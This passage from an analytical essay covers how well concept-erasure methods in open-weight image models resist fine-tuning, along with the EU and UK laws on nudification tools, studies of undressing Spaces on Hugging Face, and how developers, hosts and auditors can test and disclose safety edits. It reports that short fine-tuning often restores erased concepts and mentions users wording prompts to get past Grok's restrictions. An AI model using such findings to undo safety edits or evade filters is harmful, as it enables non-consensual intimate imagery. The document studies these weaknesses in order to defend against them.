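ResAlign did far better than the others, and its images stayed nearly as good as the original model's. But its rate of unsafe images rose from 0.14 to 6.87 percent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, a collection of user-generated images. That made it about as unsafe as ESD had been before any fine-tuning. Some of the ability to produce unsafe images, or at least to relearn it quickly, had survived. On four other models, including SDXL, the rate after fine-tuning was between 3.1 and 8.7 percent.

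The tests were somewhat stronger than the fine-tuning simulated in training. The standard test ran more than six times as long as the longest simulation, and Li and colleagues also tried two personalisation methods that the simulation hadn't included. ResAlign held up against both, which counts in its favour because a defence that had adapted only to the simulation would probably have failed.

An experiment that removed parts of the method found that most of the resistance came from varying the data in the simulated fine-tuning. With none of the new parts, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 percent. Adding the simulated fine-tuning alone reduced it to 18.3 percent. Varying the data in the simulation brought it down to 3.2 percent, and varying the training methods as well brought it to 1.9 percent. The method might therefore be less resistant when a user's data look very different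 from anything in the simulation.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount ξ, the unwanted ability changes by roughly

g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

where g is the slope of B at the current weights and H describes its curvature. They treat ξ as random. Random changes point uphill as often as downhill, so the first part averages to zero and only the curvature matters. On this account ResAlign works by moving the model to a flat region, where small steps in any direction bring back little. That is plausible for a user who trains on dogs. Training on the unwanted content isn't random at all, since it chooses ξ to point along g, and then flatness gives much less protection.

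In experiments that mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign produced unsafe output at a much lower rate than the other methods, but its rate rose with the share of unsafe pictures. The ResAlign paper concludes that perfect resilience to harmful data is "inherently difficult-if not impossible" because someone can teach the model the erased content as if it were new. ResAlign makes recovery harder, and considerably harder when it is accidental. The results do not show that recovery becomes as hard as teaching the content to a model that never saw it.

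Kim and colleagues use a related idea to delete single training images. Their method, LASTING, searches around each image for the slightly altered copy that the model can still denoise most easily, and deletes that copy. After 300 deletions, 3.1 percent of the forgotten images had returned, compared with 7.9 percent for SISS, the method they built on. Picture quality was slightly worse, with an FID of 23.1 against 21.8. They tested only whether later deletions brought images back, which is little evidence of how well the method resists deliberate fine-tuning.

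### Teaching the model a replacement

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, think erasures are easy to undo because the training never properly finishes. Some methods increase the model's error on the unwanted pictures, which can rise without limit. Others train the model to match its own prediction for a different concept, which keeps shifting as the model trains. The developer therefore has to stop somewhere, which leaves the weights near the original ones and not ideal even for the pictures the model should keep. Further training on those pictures then tends to move the weights back towards the originals.

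Their method, DiMUM, gives the training an end point. To erase Van Gogh's style, they pair prompts that ask for it with abstract pictures from the data they want to keep. They then train the model on these false pairs and the ordinary data together, using its original training loss. If the training converges, the model draws abstract pictures when a prompt asks for Van Gogh, and it has little left to learn from the ordinary data, so a user who later trains it on similar data should hardly change the weights.

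Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles. They erased Van Gogh's style and then trained the model on pictures in the other styles. The middle columns of the table give the highest percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as Van Gogh during this recovery training. The headings show how long the erasure took, as a share of the fine-tuning on all 50 styles.

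| Method | Erasure of 5% | Erasure of 10% | Erasure of 25% | FID at 10% | FID at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 100 | 100 | 99 | 56.8 | 70.5 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 100 | 98 | 62.7 | 54.5 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| SHS | 60 | 35 | 12 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 | 1 | 40.9 | 48.1 |

A picture counted as Van Gogh if the classifier ranked his style in its top three. Random guessing among 50 styles would succeed 6 percent of the time, so DiMUM's rates of 1 and 2 percent mean the style had essentially not returned. DiMUM also had the best FID at the middle length. This is a strong result, and the test was far longer than any Li and colleagues ran.

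However, part of the resistance comes from erasing for longer. With SalUn, recovery fell from 78 percent after the shortest erasure to 9 percent after the longest, when its picture quality was also better than DiMUM's. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small generator trained on ten classes of tiny pictures. After DiMUM had erased cats, recovery training brought them back in up to 72 percent of pictures. Doubling the length of the erasure reduced this to 25 percent, and doubling it again reduced it to below 6 percent. Much longer erasure would lose its advantage over training a new model.

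The explanation based on unfinished training is only partly convincing. It predicts that methods that raise the error on unwanted content will be the most fragile, and in the small generator they were. But ResAlign also uses such a loss, and it was the most resistant method in Li and colleagues' tests. Those tests were much shorter, so the two results don't contradict each other outright, but they suggest that an erasure can resist ordinary fine-tuning without settling at a new end point.

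DiMUM is also a doubtful case of removal. Its loss changes what the model draws for prompts that mention Van Gogh, but does not penalise the model for keeping the ability to paint swirling skies. Yuan and colleagues argue from research on memorisation that learning new pictures for a prompt makes the model forget the old ones. This may be true of the prompt, but a model that forgets what "Van Gogh" refers to may still be able to paint in his style. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar in text, adding documents full of false biology to the training data, and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

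Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM only with recovery training on the other styles, using data that excluded Van Gogh. This should be the easiest test for DiMUM to pass, because the training minimises almost the same error that DiMUM has already minimised. The test therefore measures whether the method met its own objective. Finding out whether the erasure is irreversible, the aim stated in the paper's title, would require training the model on a few Van Gogh paintings and comparing it with a model that never learned his style.

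### The conflict with adaptability

To make a concept harder to recover than it would be to teach to a model that was never trained on it, a developer has to make the edited model unusually bad at learning that concept. This is difficult to do without making the model worse at learning in general.

Li and colleagues' personalisation tests show that their model lost little of its ability to learn new subjects. When they taught it a particular dog, its pictures resembled the dog almost as closely as the original model's did, with similarity scores of 0.947 and 0.953 respectively. It was slightly worse at learning faces and slightly better at learning an artistic style. This is good for ordinary users, but it also means that someone with a few pictures of an erased subject could teach the model that subject again.

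Suppose a developer could somehow freeze a model's response to "windmill" so that no training could change it. In the two-by-two example, the vectors for "windmill" and "barn" overlap by 0.6. Each training step on "barn" would then correct only 64 percent as much of the error as before, because the frozen part no longer learns. For a word with an overlap of 0.95, perhaps "wind turbine", each step would correct only about 10 percent as much. The freeze would most hinder users with good reasons to train the model on similar subjects, such as an engineering firm that wants pictures of its turbines.

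According to Aladawi and colleagues, the method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) simulates malicious fine-tuning and deliberately makes harmless concepts related to the erased one break down when someone attempts it. Trying to bring back the erased concept then damages the material needed to draw it. In their comparison, this kept golf balls from returning at any stage, with a highest rate of 22.5 percent, but Van Gogh's style returned at the seventh stage. Training took about two hours, compared with six minutes for their own method. They object that the breakdown doesn't distinguish between malicious and legitimate users. The weights respond to the training data, and a sports shop's pictures may look a lot like those of someone trying to recover golf balls.

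Tamper resistance therefore conflicts with one of the main reasons people choose open-weight models, which is the freedom to fine-tune them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse particular fine-tuning jobs and allow the rest, but a developer that releases the weights cannot. The conflict is mildest when the material needed for recovery is scarce, as photographs of a private person may be. O'Brien and colleagues' models could learn new biology perfectly well, and the missing subject was protected by the amount of specialised text needed to teach it.

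## Consequences for releasing image models as open weights

A developer that publishes an image model usually describes its safeguards in a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the files. People will take that description to apply to the model they download and to whatever they or others then do with it. For most erased models this would be a mistake, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

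1. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it.
2. Suppression often fails after a cheap alteration.
3. A developer can't recall a model that other people have copied.
4. Therefore a safety claim about an open-weight model should rest on tests of the model after alteration.

Users can alter the weights of an open-weight model, and some do so to get forbidden pictures. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found in May 2023 that offenders were sharing a guide to building their own models from illegal images.

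Fine-tuning reversed many erasures cheaply but not all of them, so "often" is as strong a word as the experiments support.

There is good evidence that released models are hard to recall. Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai could delete its own copies, but not the ones people had already saved.

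The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a safety claim is about what people can do with the model. A developer could claim only that the model as supplied rarely draws windmills, which ordinary tests would be enough to support. The argument is therefore about what developers say, and doesn't show that they should never release a suppressed model. A developer might find that an edit fails after fine-tuning, say so, and still have good reasons to release it.

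### What people do with open image models

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, looked at how people use such models on Hugging Face. It was published on 28 July 2026, when the platform hosted more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser without installing anything.

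Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each one, in a single plain sentence, to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

In another part of the study, a language model looked for filters in the source code of the most-liked Spaces that produce pictures or video. It found a check on the output in only 3 percent of them, and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures. The true share with some kind of filter may be higher, because a Space can load a filter from a software library or send its requests to an outside service that has one. Bouchaud and Semenzin checked a sample of their other automated classifications by hand, but mention no such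 check for this one. Still, the figure would have to be far too low to change the impression that filters are rare.

To measure demand, researchers put up decoy image-editing Spaces that returned an error message after visitors uploaded a photograph and typed a request. In one week the decoys collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, and a language model classified 73 percent of them as sexual. Of those, 83 percent, or about 60 percent of all submissions, asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. Nearly all the people pictured in these requests were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor.

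These are percentages of submissions, not people. Bouchaud and Semenzin deliberately recorded nothing that could identify a visitor, so someone who got an error and reworded the request ten times may be counted ten times. They also can't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

They call 73 percent a lower bound because they had not advertised the decoys for sexual content, but this is doubtful because unfiltered tools probably attract an unusually high share of such requests. Almost any image editor can remove a background, but someone who wants to undress a classmate has to look for one without filters. The share on other Spaces could therefore be lower or higher. Even a much lower share would mean a large number of requests on a platform of this size.

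The study is good evidence about hosting. These Spaces run on machines that Hugging Face provides, so visitors couldn't switch off a filter there. The company's policy already prohibits sexual content made without consent. Two days after the study appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face raising concerns about what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

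The study provides no evidence about erasure, because Bouchaud and Semenzin did not fine-tune any of the models and don't say whether anyone had tried to erase anything from them. When a model produces a picture on request, visitors have no safeguard to reverse. The two models that did not comply might have been trained on filtered data, had their weights edited, or been too poor at the task.

The results suggest a limit to what erasure could achieve in an image editor. A private person's face is otherwise the best candidate for removal, but here the user supplies the face in a photograph. Only 3.6 percent of the requests concerned recognisable people, and no developer could have listed the other people in advance, so erasing faces would have blocked almost none of the requests. A developer would have to remove the ability to draw realistic nudity, a much broader concept, and Stability AI's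 experience with version 2.0 suggests that this can make a model worse at drawing people in general.

### Four objections

Erasing a concept from one copy of a model changes little if anyone can still download the original, as they can with Stable Diffusion 1.4. An edited copy protects only those who choose to use it, such as a school that wants a generator for its pupils. The developer of a new model, however, can keep the unedited weights private.

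Defenders of a new release can still argue that it does little additional harm because other open models already draw the same things. For edits that undress people, the result for the nine image-editing models supports them. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, and a developer who relies on it should say that the ability is already widely available.

Another objection is that an edit can be useful even if it is easy to undo, because most people never try to undo it. Visitors to the decoy Spaces only had to upload a picture and type a sentence, and probably few of them know how to fine-tune a model. If plain requests failed everywhere, some of them would give up, though nobody knows how many.

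If one person spends ten minutes restoring a suppressed concept and shares the result as an adapter or a Space, 10,000 others can use it without repeating the work. Suppression therefore deters casual users only until a restored version becomes easy to find. It protects against accidental outputs for longer, because a school that uses the model as supplied isn't affected by restored versions. Even this protection can fail when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. A developer can fairly claim both benefits, as long as the model card also reports what happens after fine-tuning.

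The objection that a determined user can train the concept in anyway is harder to answer, because even complete removal may only briefly delay someone who has a few pictures. The case for verifiable removal still holds, but testing after alteration can only stop a developer from claiming protection that doesn't exist. For some concepts, the tests will show that no known edit helps much against such a user. The developer then has to choose between releasing the weights anyway, offering the model only through a hosted service, and not offering it at all.

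The last objection is that strict demands could push out open research, because a university group or a volunteer project may not be able to afford the lawyers and test teams that large companies with closed models can. Some of the testing is quick, however. Liu and Zhang's two recovery methods took about ten minutes together on a gaming graphics card, so running both on ten concepts would take less than two hours. Testing a larger model would take longer but would still cost very little compared with training it.

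Few small groups could afford to train a whole model as a control that has never seen the targeted content. It therefore makes sense to ask for this control only from developers who claim removal. Those who claim suppression need only the cheap tests, and those who make no safety claim for an edit need no tests to support it.

Asking more of open releases before publication may give closed firms some advantage, and legal uncertainty may deter small developers more than computing costs do. The extra requirements are still reasonable, because a developer of open weights can't correct a failure for every user after release. Closed services also fail, as when users found wording that got past the restrictions on xAI's Grok, but their owners can correct the failure on the server for every user at once.

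### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or show the person in sexually explicit activity. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

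The ban applies to deployers, who use a system, and providers, who put one on the market or into service. Deployers break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Generating it by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does lawful use of a system that should have had better safeguards.

Providers break the rule if the system is meant for making such material. They also break it if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition applies only where a user can get the material without "significant technical modification" of the system.

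A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the legal articles, describes adequate safeguards. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable misuse. Examples include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, and giving people a way to report abuse. Concept erasure isn't listed, but the wording doesn't rule it out. The ban also doesn't require removal. Providers may still develop general image-generating ability, and the ban doesn't cover nude pictures of adults who aren't identifiable.

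It is less clear whether the ban applies to someone who only publishes weights. Both prohibitions apply to an "AI system", and neither mentions weights. A recital in the original AI Act says that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, weights alone would fall outside the ban, and the person who builds a Space around them would be the provider.

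Other parts of the law suggest that the ban can apply to open-source releases. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. The new recital also mentions open-source release as a factor in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable, so its drafters evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases. Developers often publish weights together with code that runs them, and that package looks much more like a system than the weights do alone.

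If an open release does fall under the ban, whether suppression is enough depends largely on what "significant technical modification" means, which the European Union's text does not define. If loading an adapter or fine-tuning for a few minutes counts as significant, the provider has to consider only the model as supplied, and suppression may be enough. If it doesn't count, an edit that a user can reverse in minutes will be hard to defend as adequate.

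The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models offer one possible yardstick. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who significantly modifies such a model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a third would be about 50,000 GPU-hours. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth run took four minutes, several hundred thousand times less, although on a different kind of processor. By that standard, restoring an erased concept falls far short of a significant modification. But the guidelines were written for a different question, and a court might care more about the skill a user needs than about computing time.

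The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The guidelines would be a good place to clarify whether a short fine-tuning run counts. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. The Brussels Times does not list Hugging Face among those asked.

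In the AI Forensics study, Bouchaud and Semenzin call the ban a step forward but note that its wording may be too narrow. Stan describes the study as more critical, writing that it expects the ban to miss the point because the tools sit on Hugging Face rather than in apps. That objection seems too strong, because a Hugging Face Space that undresses people is a working system whether or not anyone calls it an app. It is much less certain that the ban covers the underlying model.

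### The United Kingdom's offences

British law comes closer to covering weights directly. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images of a person. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which surely covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

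The words "for use as" narrow the offence a good deal. A court must decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. An adapter built to undress people would easily meet this test, but a general image model that can also draw nudes probably would not, unless its developer advertised it for that purpose.

Someone who does meet the test has a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. A developer who relied on a reversible edit would have to persuade a court that nothing more was reasonable, and a published way of making the edit last longer would weaken that argument. The Act doesn't say whether a developer must expect users to alter the weights.

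Hosts have their own exemption. A provider of an internet service doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know the file was such a generator and removes it promptly after finding out. This protects a host that acts on reports but gives it little reason to search for these generators. The Act also requires companies to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

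Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers generators of child sexual abuse images, is stricter because it makes possession alone an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. People accused of possessing or supplying such a generator have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Hosts get the same exemption as under section 99. The official text lists section 72 as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

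### Work for developers, hosts and auditors

Developers can do the most, because they have the unedited weights and can still decide not to publish. Before release, they can fine-tune the edited model on pictures of the erased concept, on closely related pictures and on unrelated ones, and record how often the concept returns in each case. They can repeat these tests with adapters, since many users train only those. If the model accepts reference pictures, they should test those too.

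Developers should say which part of the model they edited, since a user can replace an edited text encoder with the public original. The model card should state the size of each test but needn't explain the quickest way to restore the removed concept. Developers can give the full procedure to an auditor in confidence.

Developers have a reason not to test whether their safety edits can be reversed. A company that reports that its edit fails after ten minutes of fine-tuning has documented that misuse was foreseeable, and foreseeability is part of the European legal standard. A company that never tested may find it easier to plead ignorance. Regulators could remove this incentive by counting published tests among the reasonable steps they expect and treating a failure to test as a fault.

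Hosts can check prompts, uploaded pictures and results on their own machines. They can also test Spaces automatically. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) demonstrates a prototype that gives a Space a picture of a person, requests an edit, and checks the result with two classifiers. One detects sexual content, and the other compares the faces in the original and edited pictures, since the result is abusive only if it still shows an identifiable person.

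Bouchaud and Faddoul reject the argument that a host can't moderate Spaces because each one runs its creator's own code. They point out that 83 percent of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use the same software framework, Gradio, which lets a program send them requests. By August 2026 the prototype had found several Spaces that would undress people in pictures. It still depends on someone choosing how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Its nudity classifier misses requests that sexualise a person who stays dressed, and its face comparison can't work when a user names a celebrity without uploading a picture. This last limit matters less because 96 percent of the abusive requests to the decoys concerned people who weren't public figures.

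Hosts can also compare each new upload with models they have removed before, which would have caught exact copies of the ones Civitai banned. Changing a single weight defeats an exact comparison, so hosts would need to measure similarity too. When Transformer asked Hugging Face about such models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson said that the company's team was always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, including content that people report. She didn't answer when asked whether the company searched for the models itself.

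Auditors and regulators can ask for evidence that the public doesn't see. The most useful are the developer's test records, private access to both the edited and unedited weights, and an account of what the developer removed from the training data. An auditor should also run recovery tests the developer hasn't seen, using different images and training methods, so that the developer can't tune the edit to pass them. If the developer claims removal, the auditor can ask for a comparison with a control model that was never trained on the targeted content, or ask the developer to say "suppression" instead of "removal".

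Some content can't be tested this way, because producing it is a crime. The European regulation allows for testers who have a defence under national law, and section 72 has defences for crime prevention and for people who assist Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. An auditor could instead apply the developer's erasure method to a harmless concept and try to recover it. This would show whether the method tends to resist recovery, but recovery varied so much between objects that the result might not apply to the illegal content.

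*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to audit suspicious models without generating images. It combines several signs that someone fine-tuned a model on illegal images, including patterns in the weights. The method still needs testing in controlled experiments. If it works, it will help identify models that offenders have already altered, which is a different task from showing that a released model resists alteration.

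### An example of an honest safety statement

A model card could describe an erasure in a few sentences. The company and the figures in this example are invented.

> Example Labs edited the weights of this model so that it rarely draws windmills, but the edit suppresses the concept without removing it. Example Labs generated 1,000 pictures from 1,000 different English prompts that named or described windmills. A classifier found no windmills in them, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 0.3 percent. Training on pictures of windmills reverses the edit. After twenty minutes of training on 50 such pictures, the model drew a windmill in 81 percent of tests, compared with 6 percent after the same amount of training on pictures of furniture. Example Labs has not tested prompts in other languages or compared this model with one that never saw a windmill. It has not published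 the unedited model, but other open-weight models can draw windmills. Anyone who needs to reliably prevent pictures of windmills should run the model on a server they control and filter its output.

The statement would be less attractive in an announcement than "safe by design", and a developer might want to leave out the 81 percent. But different readers can learn what they need from it. A publisher of picture books that uses the model as supplied can expect very few windmills. A furniture shop that plans to train the model on photos of its own sofas can see that a few windmills may come back, and that it should check its version before putting the generated pictures in a catalogue.
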